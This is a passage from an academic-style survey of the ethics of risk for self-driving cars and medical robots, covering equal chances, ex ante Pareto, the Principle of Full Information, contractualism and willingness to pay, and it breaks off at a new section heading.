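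Unequal chances are only one possible concern about the three prospects. *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (Bovens 2014) distinguishes four concerns and measures them all with the same formula, which gives two unequal numbers a value below their average. At one strength, the formula averages their square roots and squares the result, so 16 and 4 count as 9 instead of 10. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, one of each counts as 0.25 instead of 0.5. The concerns differ in what is compared: two people's chances, two people's fates once the coin has landed, the average result under heads and under tails, or one person's fate under heads and under tails.

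| What the system cares about | Fixed victim | Coin toss | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal chances | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding multiple deaths | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sparing each person a gamble | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Diamond's objection is about equal chances, so it counts against the fixed victim but does not distinguish the coin toss from the shared fate. A preference for equal outcomes favours the shared fate, because Ann and Bob then live or die together. Bovens cites a ranking by Chew and Sagi that puts the shared fate first, the coin toss second and the fixed victim last, which follows from valuing both equal chances and equal outcomes. Their example is a mother who is dividing something between two children and wants to prevent envy. That reason hardly applies to two strangers in the road,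 though a couple might prefer to live or die together.

Aversion to multiple deaths favors the opposite choice, since only the shared fate can kill two people. One reason for this aversion is that a crash with many victims can devastate a family or overwhelm a small hospital. Another is that society as a whole might end up badly off, but this reason is weak when many crashes happen independently. In a thousand crashes like this one, always choosing the shared fate would cause 1,000 deaths on average, and the total would usually be within about 60 of that. The aversion makes more sense for a software fault that could strike a whole fleet on the same day.

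The last row shows that a reasonable concern can lead to a very bad choice. Bovens defends planners who take fewer risks for other people than those people would take for themselves, because it is harder to accept having gambled and lost on someone else's behalf. This concern supports choosing the fixed victim, since nobody faces a gamble if the car is certain to kill Ann, but certainty is only valuable to a person if the certain outcome is tolerable.

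### The argument from full information

The main argument against Diamond uses the **Principle of Full Information**, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, treat as a basic requirement of rationality. If you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. The same applies to being indifferent between them.

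This principle implies that the coin toss is no better than the fixed victim policy of always steering at Ann. If the coin lands heads, Ann dies under both policies. If it lands tails, Ann dies under the fixed victim policy and Bob dies under the coin toss, and by anonymity about outcomes these are equally bad. Someone who knew how the coin would land would therefore be indifferent in either case.

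The argument doesn't extend to the shared fate, which kills one more person than the coin toss if the coin lands heads and one fewer if it lands tails. Someone with full information would prefer the coin toss if the coin lands heads and the shared fate if it lands tails, so the principle doesn't rank the two options.

Broome replies that the argument describes the outcomes without including the chance each person had of living. If Bob dies after a coin toss, he had an even chance, whereas Ann has no chance if the car simply steers at her. Once the descriptions include these chances, the coin toss has the less unfair outcome whether it lands heads or tails, so the Principle of Full Information supports Diamond's judgment instead of refuting it.

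Whether the fact belongs in the description depends on why equal chances are fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take two accounts from David Wasserman. On the **prophylactic view**, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. If the person choosing is already known to be impartial, a lottery adds nothing, and the original argument stands. On the **distributive view**, a chance of survival is itself a good, and a lottery shares it equally. Once Bob has lost, the chance does nothing for his welfare, but it is still true that he was treated fairly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not choose between these accounts and argue that the principle is compatible with both.

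Broome's reply therefore succeeds only if the distributive view is right, and it has a drawback. If a description could include any fact about how an outcome came about, anyone could avoid the Principle of Full Information by adding such a fact. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but they say this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether this is possible without contradiction. In this case, there is at least an independent reason for the addition, since people who lose out often complain that they never had a chance.

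A more radical reply keeps ex ante Pareto and rejects the principle for moral rankings. Bradley and Stefánsson show that, if everyone has the same attitude to risk, the lottery is then better exactly when inequality aversion in the moral ranking exceeds individuals' risk aversion. Suppose $100 can go to Ann, or to whichever of Ann and Bob wins a coin toss. A planner dislikes inequality enough to consider one person having $100 and the other nothing only as good as each having $40. If neither Ann nor Bob minds risk, the toss is as good for each as a certain $50, so it is better than giving Ann the money. If they dislike risk so much that the toss is worth only $30 to each, it is worse.

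Bradley and Stefánsson's preferred theory treats chances as goods that can have diminishing value. Raising someone's chance of survival from zero to one half might be worth more than raising it from one half to certainty. Two even chances would then be worth more than one certainty, and a system that added up value would toss a coin to decide whom to save. This explains Diamond's judgment without any special concern for equality, but only if people value chances in this way. On a rival theory, someone who dislikes risk might value an even chance of survival at a quarter of certain survival. Two such chances would together be worth half as much as one person's certain survival.

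Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, raise a similar problem for AI systems. If expected harms are simply added up, a policy that is certain to harm one person gets the same total as one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. They discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to adjust each probability with a weighting function before adding. The result depends heavily on the function. Suppose it leaves certainty unchanged but turns 50 per cent into 42 per cent and 1 per cent into 5 per cent. A coin toss between two people then has a total weighted harm of 0.84, so it ranks as better than harming a fixed victim, which has a total of 1. A lottery among a hundred people has a total of 5, so it ranks as worse.

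Beckers and colleagues note that people sometimes treat small probabilities as zero. A car company that did this could expose each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death and record no harm, even though, on average, one of them would die.

### Against ex ante Pareto

Diamond keeps ex ante Pareto but drops the requirement that the moral ranking satisfy expected utility theory. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that we must reject ex ante Pareto, at least in some cases. In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). A second medicine would leave one child with excellent vision (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each child would have an even chance of getting the better outcome.

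The risky medicine gives each child an expected utility of 0.825, compared with 0.8 for the safe one, so Teresa should choose the risky medicine under ex ante Pareto. But suppose she thinks, as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do, that helping the worse-off child matters enough to make 0.8 for each child better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. She would then choose the safe medicine if she knew which child would be the lucky one, whether Adam or Bill. By the Principle of Full Information, she should therefore choose it even though she doesn't know.

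Teresa might defend the risky medicine by telling each child's guardian that it was the better bet for that child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians would agree only because they don't know what will happen. Fully informed guardians would disagree with each other, and Teresa already knows she would side with the guardian of the child who stood to lose.

This argument against ex ante Pareto depends on the priority Teresa gives to the worse-off child. Someone who just adds up utilities would prefer 1.65 to 1.6 in either case, and would choose the risky medicine with or without full information. The argument also doesn't apply if only one person is at risk, or if everyone would gain or lose together, because someone with full information would then choose different options in different cases.

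Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, finds ex ante Pareto very hard to resist when everyone has the same evidence, is rational and knows what is good for them. A planner who overrules people in those conditions gives them all prospects that they themselves judge to be worse. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that Teresa owns the treatment, so she doesn't interfere with any choice that the children or their guardians have a right to make. This reply is less convincing for a driverless car, which puts people at risk without giving them anything they lacked. Those people seem to have a stronger claim to have their own view of the danger respected.

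Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that an agent acting for people may have good reason to follow their prospects. They discuss the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties, because the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. They argue that public officials must also care about fairness between the women, so a slight expected benefit to each is not enough to justify a policy. The same would apply to a road regulator considering software that slightly improved everyone's prospects but left more people with severe injuries.

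### When the only outcomes are life and death

The conflict between ex ante Pareto and the Principle of Full Information disappears if the only outcomes are life and death and fewer deaths are always better. If an option gives everyone a lower risk of death, it has fewer expected deaths, so it must result in fewer deaths than the alternative in at least one possible case. Someone with full information would therefore not always prefer the alternative. Teresa's problem depended on outcomes between perfect sight and blindness.

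In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) study this binary setting. They begin with two people whose risks are independent, so one person's death does not change the other's chance of dying. They classify ways of evaluating these prospects as ex ante, which depend on each person's risk, or ex post, which depend on how many people die. They find that one can respect ex ante and ex post aims together more often than in the general case, where Harsanyi's theorem applies.

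A little algebra shows why. Let *p* and *q* be Ann's and Bob's risks of death. Score one death as 1 and two deaths as 2 + *k*. The expected score of any prospect, where lower is better, is:

*p* + *q* + *k* × (the probability that both die)

If *k* is zero, the formula counts expected deaths. A positive *k* expresses aversion to multiple deaths. If *k* is negative, two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, which expresses a preference for equal outcomes. *k* must be above −1 for two deaths to be worse than one.

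When the risks are independent, the probability that both die is *pq*, so the score is *p* + *q* + *kpq*. Raising Ann's risk always makes the score worse, because each unit of extra risk adds 1 + *kq*, which is positive. The same is true for Bob. Every ex post view of this kind therefore satisfies ex ante Pareto, whether it favours equal outcomes or gives extra weight to avoiding multiple deaths.

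The score also depends on how equally the risk is divided. Suppose the two risks must add up to 20 per cent. If Ann bears all of it, the score is 0.2. If each person bears 10 per cent, it is 0.2 + 0.01*k*. Someone who prefers equal outcomes will therefore want to share the risk equally, while someone averse to multiple deaths will want to concentrate it on one person, since two people can't both die if one is safe.

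This also affects who should get extra protection, a question that Bovens and Fleurbaey examine for different aims. Suppose Ann's risk is 90 per cent, Bob's is 10 per cent, and a system can lower either by 10 percentage points. With *k* at 0.5, protecting Bob improves the score by 0.145 and protecting Ann by only 0.105. A system averse to multiple deaths would therefore protect Bob, who is already much safer. That seems a strong reason not to use this aversion to divide risk between two people.

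This agreement requires both restrictions. Without independence, ex post views can conflict with ex ante Pareto. If a skid has a 49 per cent chance of killing both Ann and Bob, it is safer for each of them than a coin toss. But with *k* at 0.1, the skid scores 1.029 and the coin toss scores 1, so the coin toss ranks as better because its score is lower. A negative *k* causes similar conflicts in the other direction. Only *k* = 0 always avoids them, which is Harsanyi's result again. He proved it by comparing a joint toss with a split toss, neither of which has independent risks.

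The restriction to life and death matters because a person's prospects then depend only on their risk of death. If injuries are possible, one person might be certain of a utility of 0.8 while another has an even chance of 1 or 0.6. Both have an expected utility of 0.8, so ex ante Pareto treats the two prospects as equally good for them, but a view that gives extra weight to bad outcomes treats the second as worse.

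In ordinary driving, these ex post concerns make almost no difference as long as the risks are independent. Under the earlier manoeuvre B, the two highest risks are 4 and 5 per 100,000, so the chance that any given two people both die is at most 2 in a billion. The difference in expected deaths between A and B is thousands of times larger than any effect of multiple deaths. A preference for equal outcomes therefore cannot justify choosing B, and the only egalitarian reason to choose it is that it divides the chances more equally. The calculation would change if a single crash were likely to kill all three people.

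### Whether a car should draw lots

On most of these views, randomising is pointless. If a system scores outcomes and averages the scores, a lottery between two manoeuvres can never score higher than the better of the two. The system might as well steer at Ann if its scoring is based on the number of deaths or on avoiding multiple deaths, and it should attempt the skid if its scoring favours equal outcomes. If two manoeuvres have the same score, it can use any rule to break the tie.

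On the distributive view, the car should toss a coin between Ann and Bob, or attempt the skid, which gives them the same chances. The prophylactic view doesn't clearly require a lottery, because a published rule such as "always steer left" already rules out favouritism, and inspectors can check it more easily than a random number generator. If a company keeps its software secret, claiming that the car chose by lottery won't reassure anyone.

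A programmer who accepts Diamond's judgment must still decide how close to equal two options have to be before the car draws lots. Suppose Ann would have a 90 per cent chance of dying if hit and Bob would be certain to die. Steering at Ann causes 0.9 expected deaths, and tossing a coin to choose between them causes 0.95. Diamond's judgment doesn't settle whether fairness justifies the extra 0.05, because it covers only cases in which it would be no better to save one person than the other. A car that drew lots only when its estimates were exactly equal would almost never do so, but drawing them whenever the estimates were close would sometimes cause extra deaths.

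The programmer would also have to add the lottery to the motion planner as an option. If the planner replans from scratch many times a second, as the Munich planner does, it must draw once and keep to the result. Otherwise it could swerve back and forth between Ann and Bob. On Broome's account, there is no reason to draw again, because both of them have already had their chance.

It is also unclear what counts as giving someone a chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention that a physically random process may contribute more to fairness than mere ignorance of what will happen. If so, breaking ties by which pedestrian a car's camera detected first would be a poor substitute for a random draw, even if nobody could have predicted the result.

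A person's chances can also depend on how we describe that person. If a car always steers left, the person on the left has no chance of escaping harm. But if Ann is standing there and might just as easily have been standing on the right, she had an even chance. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that ex ante Pareto is not completely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick that person out. It considers two ways of completing the definition and finds that one turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. Anyone who wants cars to equalise chances also has to say whether those chances belong to Ann or to the person on the left.

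## Programming before the victims are known

Programmers write a self-driving car's rules long before Ann steps into the road, and they don't know that she will be the person at risk. A human driver can see her. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, ask whether this difference can make it permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person at the scene to do.

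They argue that it can, and so they reject what they call the **Reduction to Acts Thesis**. According to this thesis, people may program a machine to act in a certain way in a situation if and only if an impartial human could permissibly act that way in the same situation. If the thesis were true, someone programming a car for a crash would only have to work out what an impartial person should do in that crash.

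The thesis seems plausible because the effects of hitting Ann are the same whether a person or a machine is steering. But Francis and Karhu point out that machines have no duties. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread. In that sense of "ought", a weapon ought to fire whenever it receives a properly authorised order, even at an innocent civilian, but it doesn't follow that a human operator ought to fire it.

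A programmer gives a machine a disposition, which it may act on once, many times or never. Even if the machine never acts on it, the disposition can have effects if other people know about it. Francis and Karhu imagine police robots that respond to any kidnapping by killing everyone present, hostages included. If would-be kidnappers knew this, there might never be a kidnapping. It could therefore be permissible to program the robots this way, although no officer could permissibly order such an attack. The example depends on the threat deterring kidnappers almost every time, because a single kidnapper who hasn't heard of the policy would get the hostages killed.

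Francis and Karhu consider replacing the thesis with one about dispositions, on which people may program a machine to act in a certain way if and only if an impartial human facing the same pattern of situations could permissibly acquire the disposition to act that way. They don't commit to this version. Becoming disposed to torture llamas might be bad for you even if you never met one, but that worry doesn't apply to a machine.

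### Rare conflicts and large fleets

Another argument against the thesis starts from the fact that a car would rarely have to choose between respecting someone's rights and doing the most good. Francis and Karhu attribute it to Talbot and colleagues (2017), who suggest that as a harm becomes less likely, the moral objection to imposing it might shrink faster than the reason to provide an equally unlikely benefit. It could then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01 per cent chance of death for a 0.01 per cent chance of curing the headaches. On this view, a programmer could ignore rights in any situation the car would probably never face.

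Francis and Karhu doubt that harms and benefits differ in this way, and reply that the argument would cover very little even if they did. If each of a company's 100,000 cars has a 0.01 per cent chance of facing the situation, ten will face it on average, and the chance that none will is 0.9999<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 0.0045 per cent.

Talbot and colleagues could answer that programming each car is a separate decision, but it is hard to believe that the killings become permissible because more people share in the decision. If 100,000 owners each programmed their own car, the same ten situations would arise on average, and the victims would still die.

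### The medical robot

Francis and Karhu's main argument concerns uncertainty about who will be harmed. Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. They have a disease that will develop into the same stage in all three, equally likely to be A, B or AB. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug cures those two but kills the patient who would otherwise have been safe. In the basic version, a medical robot must give the drug to all three patients or to none.

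| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

In Case One, a human operator directs the robot and knows the stage. If the stage is A, giving the drug means killing Ali, who is in no danger, to save the other two. Francis and Karhu expect most people to object, including many who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Philippa Foot and Thomson both thought it wrong to make a gas to save five patients if making it would send lethal fumes into a healthy person's room.

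In Case Two, the disease has already developed, but the operator doesn't know the stage and must decide immediately. The drug cuts each patient's chance of death from two-thirds to one-third, so giving it seems permissible.

In Case Three, the disease has not yet developed. A programmer must decide now, irreversibly, whether the robot will give the drug later, once the stage is known. The programmer knows no more than the operator in Case Two and can offer each patient the same reduction in risk. If programming the robot to give the drug is permissible here, and giving it in Case One is wrong, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

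Both judgments are necessary. A utilitarian would also give the drug in Case One, and someone who refused to give it in all three cases would also have no objection to the thesis.

### One drug for each patient

The operator in Case Two knows that the drug will kill somebody. Francis and Karhu adapt an argument from Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) to show that giving it is still permissible. Hare holds that it is permissible to act in an individual's expected interests, and that many such acts may add up to an act towards a group.

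Case Four is like Case Two except that there are three drugs, each of which affects only one patient. Ali's drug lowers his chance of death from two-thirds to one-third and does nothing to anyone else, so the operator may give it, even though if Ali dies, the operator will have killed him instead of letting him die. Similarly, a surgeon may perform an operation with a one-third risk of death on an unconscious patient whose cancer is two-thirds likely to kill him.

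The same reasoning applies to Bianca and Annabelle, whatever the others have received. Francis and Karhu conclude that the operator may give all three drugs. Giving all three has exactly the same effects as giving the single drug in Case Two. The table shows how many people die as the operator adds each drug.

| Drugs given | Deaths at stage A | Deaths at stage B | Deaths at stage AB | Expected deaths |
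|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ali's | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Ali's and Bianca's | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone might accept each drug separately but reject all three together, because only then is the operator certain to kill someone. But nobody thinks a surgeon should turn patients away just because performing the risky operation on a hundred of them would be practically certain to kill someone. The chance that all hundred would survive is less than one in a hundred million billion.

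### The conflict with full information

The conclusion conflicts with the Principle of Full Information, the principle that if you know you would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, you should rank them that way now. The operator knows that one stage or another has developed, and that giving the drug to all three would be wrong whichever stage it is. By the principle, giving it to all three is also wrong in Case Two.

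The principle does not forbid any single drug, because each saves its patient at two stages and kills that patient at the third. Anyone who accepts the principle and objects to the killing in Case One must therefore say that the operator may give any one drug but not all three.

Francis and Karhu give up the principle instead, at least for people who hold common-sense moral views. Many such people think that preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Delivering millions of aspirins for minor pains adds traffic, which is bound to kill somebody. If these people had full information, they would put the victim first and stop the deliveries, but hardly anyone believes we should stop them.

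The example is awkward for Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who defend the principle, because Voorhoeve is also a leading defender of the view about headaches. Others could keep the principle by allowing enough headaches to outweigh a death. They could still object to killing in Case One, since that objection isn't about headaches, but they would then have to refuse the drug in Case Two. Refusing it would leave Ali with twice the risk of death, and the rule against killing would do nothing to protect him.

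### Whether a machine's killing needs its own justification

The philosopher Johann Frick would reject the program in Case Three. His **Decomposition Test** (2015) applies to any procedure with successive stages, each involving a voluntary act by a person or by a machine standing in for one. Adopting the procedure is permissible only if every stage can be justified to each person at the time it happens. When the robot gives the drug, it is already clear who will die, and the killing can't be justified to that patient.

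Frick developed the Decomposition Test to solve a problem in contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. **Ex ante contractualists**, including Frick, judge a principle by the prospects it gives each person, while **ex post contractualists** judge it by what it eventually does to people. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes the problem for the ex ante version. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful, dangerous medical experiments might advance medicine so much that it improved everyone's prospects. The test excludes this rule because nobody could justify the experiments to the people undergoing them.

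Frick applies the test to machines because of a case called Automatic Experiment. A doctor can start a machine that picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, kills them in experiments and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks starting the machine is wrong, although he would allow the doctor to give all hundred a pill with a 90 per cent chance of curing each child and a 10 per cent chance of killing them. Each child's prospects are the same either way, so Frick attributes the difference to what the machine does to ten identified children.

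Francis and Karhu reply that only people's actions need justifying. We can ask whether it was right to build the machine, program it and switch it on, but when it kills, nobody is doing anything that could be justified or unjustified.

Francis and Karhu also offer a case without identified victims. In Postmortem Experiment, the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten of the children at random. Research on their bodies then cures the other ninety, and none of the children objects to being used this way after death. Every stage appears to pass the test, since pressing the button improves each child's prospects beforehand and the later research harms nobody. Yet if Automatic Experiment is wrong, Postmortem Experiment seems equally wrong. They suspect that the real objection to both is to killing children in order to use their bodies.

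That removes Frick's main reason for applying the test to machines, but it doesn't refute the test. Passing it is only a necessary condition, so a procedure can pass and still be wrong for some other reason.

### Overriding the program

Suppose the programmer sets the robot to give the drug, the disease reaches stage A, and a nurse could still switch the robot off. If giving the drug in Case One is wrong, the nurse should apparently stop the robot and save Ali. But then the programmer was right to write a program that the nurse will be right to override, which makes writing it pointless.

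Francis and Karhu prefer to answer by limiting their claim to programs that nobody can override, as in Case Three. A programmer who knows that someone will stop the robot has no reason to program it to give the drug.

Francis and Karhu also suggest that an earlier decision could make it permissible to leave the robot alone. Suppose ten people can each have ten units of a resource, or eight can have twelve each while two have five each. A lottery for the unequal shares gives everyone 10.6 units on average. After the draw, it would still be possible to share equally, but they think it plausible that people should stick to the result. The nurse might likewise let the program run.

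The comparison is limited because the lottery's losers still get half an equal share, while Ali loses his life. Making the program impossible to override also has a drawback, because nobody could then stop the robot if it misread the disease. This problem mostly concerns machines that act slowly, since a crash is usually over before anyone could intervene.

### Ambulances and organs

Some programs seem wrong even though they would improve everyone's prospects. Francis and Karhu cite an example from Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) in which a community fits its ambulances with automatic brakes that will not stop for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of a larger number of patients on board. If there are two patients and one pedestrian, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the three, the brakes lower each person's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, as the drug does.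 Hübner and White (2018) point out that, under certain conditions, a machine that killed healthy people and used each one's organs to save several others would also be in everyone's interest beforehand.

Gogoll and Müller, who want one mandatory ethics setting for all cars, seem willing to accept that any act is permissible if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Francis and Karhu take no position on this. They need only the weaker claim that being in everyone's interest beforehand gives an act some justification, which other considerations may outweigh.

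The ambulance also differs from the medical robot. Ali's drug affects only Ali, and the operator gives it for his sake. Running over the pedestrian does nothing for the pedestrian, so nobody could divide the ambulance's policy into separate treatments that each improve one person's chances and leave everyone else's unchanged. The same is true of a car that swerves into one person to avoid five, so Hare's argument doesn't apply to the swerve, and the case for programming it has to rest on the prior interests that people share. Those interests don't seem to be enough to justify the ambulance's policy, though they may be enough to justify a swerve that many people would already allow a human driver to make.

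### Whether ignorance can justify a killing

Ex post contractualists object that not knowing who the victim is shouldn't make a harm easier to justify. Suikkanen presents an example from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, and the injury to the person who hits the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of that injury, so each one's expected burden is a tenth of yours. An ex ante contractualist would therefore let you leave the mine in the field, even though everyone knows that one labourer will be badly hurt.

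Rüger (2018) gives a harsher example in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will shoot either at the one weak box, killing Zeta, or at the other 25, where breaking glass will permanently disfigure the people inside. You must choose which, or all 26 will die. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. Rüger thinks contractualists clearly should save Zeta.

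Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which is worth 9.62 on average, while shooting at the others is worth 9.52. Beforehand, then, it is in everyone's interest to let the person in the weak box die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make the killing acceptable.

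This counts most heavily against programs that risk a death to spare many people something minor, such as one that endangers a pedestrian to save passengers from bruises. In the medical robot case, there are deaths on both sides, and Rüger agrees that two equally strong claims should normally outweigh one.

Judging only by outcomes can also rule out risks that seem worth taking. In Frick's best-known case, a million children will die of a virus unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves them all but paralyses a leg in every child. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Any parent would presumably choose the second, but about a thousand children would die with it, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) argues more generally that if objections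 may rest on actual outcomes, the risks that most public policies create become hard to justify.

Suppose the money needed to rescue Jones, a trapped miner, could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 future miners from 3 to 1 per cent. Spending it on safety would save about two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death and nobody else's claim is nearly as strong. Frick doesn't claim that knowing a victim's name matters in itself. With 1,000 future miners, about 20 of whom the money could save, Frick accepts that reasoning only from the strength of each person's claim goes too far and that the total loss of life must also count.

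Steuwer's *One by one moral theory* takes a position between these two. It would discount harms only by objective risk, meaning chances that are still open, as opposed to facts that nobody knows. Someone is already in the weak box, so that person's death would count in full. The stage is also already fixed in Case Two. It isn't in Case Three, and the one-drug argument works just as well if the operator has to commit to each drug before the disease develops. Programming a car is more like Case Three, since who will be in the road next year is probably still open. However, Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist.

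### When people's chances differ

Francis and Karhu's three patients face identical odds, but road users don't. This matters because, as Fried explains in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the rule that is best for each person beforehand will be roughly the one that is best in total if possible gains and losses are evenly spread and people's attitudes to risk fall within a normal range. Fried treats uneven risks of bodily harm as exceptions because we typically don't know how individuals differ from the average, but on the roads we often do. People without cars are rarely passengers, and they know this when asked to accept a rule.

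In two invented towns of 100 people each, a car must sometimes kill either its two passengers or one pedestrian. In the first town, 60 people ride in cars and 40 never do, and everyone is equally likely to be the pedestrian. In the second, 80 people ride and 20 never do, but the pedestrian is one of those 20 nine times in ten. The table gives each person's risk of death per dilemma.

| | Passengers die | Pedestrian dies | Change in risk |
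|---|---|---|---|
| First town, each rider | 3.3% | 1.0% | −2.3 points |
| First town, each non-rider | 0% | 1.0% | +1.0 point |
| Second town, each rider | 2.5% | 0.1% | −2.4 points |
| Second town, each non-rider | 0% | 4.5% | +4.5 points |

In both towns, a rule of killing the pedestrian cuts expected deaths from two to one. But the rule isn't in everyone's interest in either town, so a programmer can't tell the non-riders that it was a good bet for them. An ex ante contractualist could still defend it in the first town, because each rider gains more than any non-rider loses. In the second town, the non-riders have the stronger complaint, even though the rule saves just as many lives.

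A programmer could restore equal chances by asking what people would accept if they didn't know whether they rode in cars. But contractualists such as Rahul Kumar, whom Fried quotes, want principles to be justifiable to each person with "no informational restrictions". Telling a woman who has never owned a car that she might have been a passenger ignores a known fact about her life.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that with many real risks, one group gains and another only loses. In his air travel example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly injured by falling debris. An ex ante contractualist would allow the flights because each person's risk is so small. But about ten people will be hit, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

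Suppose $500,000 would make up for such an injury. The airlines could pay each victim that sum, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so someone who judges them only by people's prospects has no reason to prefer the first. If the advance payment were a dollar, that person would have to prefer the second. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid.

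One reply is that people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would persuade them to forgo it, and Jeb would still have no further claim after losing his arm. A car company that justified its program only by people's prior chances would likewise have to accept that a pedestrian injured by its car had no further claim. Paying victims afterwards would avoid this and also improve the prospects of people who never ride. It would do much less for pedestrians whom the program leaves to die, since no payment can make up for that loss.

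## Following people's own preferences about risk

A system doesn't need to ask people what they want if death is the only harm at stake and they care only about surviving. Everyone then wants a lower probability of death, and their wishes conflict only because lowering one person's risk raises another's. Asking becomes useful when people want different things for themselves. Patients may disagree about whether paralysis is worse than death, and passengers about whether the car should turn left across traffic to save two minutes or go round the block. Some people dislike gambling with their health even at good odds, and some would accept danger to protect a stranger.

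### Choices within one life and between two

Suppose that death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1. X would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of death to avoid certain paralysis, and Y would accept up to 60 per cent. At those limits, each is indifferent between paralysis and the gamble, so paralysis has a utility of 0.8 for X and 0.4 for Y.

A medical robot is treating a patient, who may be X or Y. It can leave the patient paralysed, or it can operate, which has a 70 per cent chance of restoring full health and a 30 per cent chance of killing the patient. If death has a utility of 0 and full health has a utility of 1, the operation has an expected utility of 0.7. X rates life with paralysis above 0.7 and would rather be paralysed, while Y rates it below 0.7 and would rather have the operation. The robot can follow the wishes of whichever patient it is treating. It treats X and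 Y differently but remains impartial, because it would do the same for anyone who wanted the same thing.

Now suppose that a car must paralyse either X or Y and will leave the other unhurt.

| What the car does | X's utility | Y's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralyses X | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Paralyses Y | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

In the car case, a system that adds up utilities paralyses X, who seems to mind paralysis less. It injures X because of the same tolerance of paralysis that gave the robot a reason to follow X's wishes. In the operation, the patient who risks death also gets the chance of a cure, but with the car, X bears the whole loss and Y gets the whole benefit.

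It isn't even clear that X minds paralysis less, because using scales like these means simply assuming that death is equally bad for both people. If death would be less than a third as bad for Y as for X, then paralysis would also be less bad for Y, and the car has injured the wrong person by its own standard. X's answer might also reflect a dislike of gambling rather than a tolerance of paralysis. More generally, Cibinel proves that a theory that defers to people's unanimous preferences about risk must either neglect their welfare in at least one important way or give some people's welfare priority because of their attitudes to risk, even in choices that involve no risk.

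Adding up utilities also rewards exaggeration. If X claims to be willing to run a 70 per cent risk of death to avoid paralysis, the car records X's utility for paralysis as 0.3 and paralyses Y instead. But if the robot uses the same record, it would operate on X against X's real wishes. The operation would lower X's utility from 0.8 to 0.7, whereas being spared by the car would raise it from 0.8 to 1. Lying therefore benefits X if X expects to face the car's dilemma more than half as often as the robot's.

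### Paying for safety

Charging people for the protection they ask for would discourage exaggeration. Economists often measure the demand for safety by **willingness to pay**, the most someone would give up for a small reduction in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $94 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, the official US value from 2015.

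Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. Suppose people in a poorer district would pay only $20 for the same reduction in risk. A car that used each person's own figure would give them about a fifth of the weight it gave other people, and would leave them less room when passing, even though they may want to live just as much. Using one figure for everybody avoids this.

The amount a person would pay to reduce a risk is a better guide when both the money and the danger are theirs. Someone who declines to pay for an extra airbag in a car they always drive alone is weighing their own money against their own safety. But most settings that affect how a car drives also affect people outside it.

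### Settings that passengers choose

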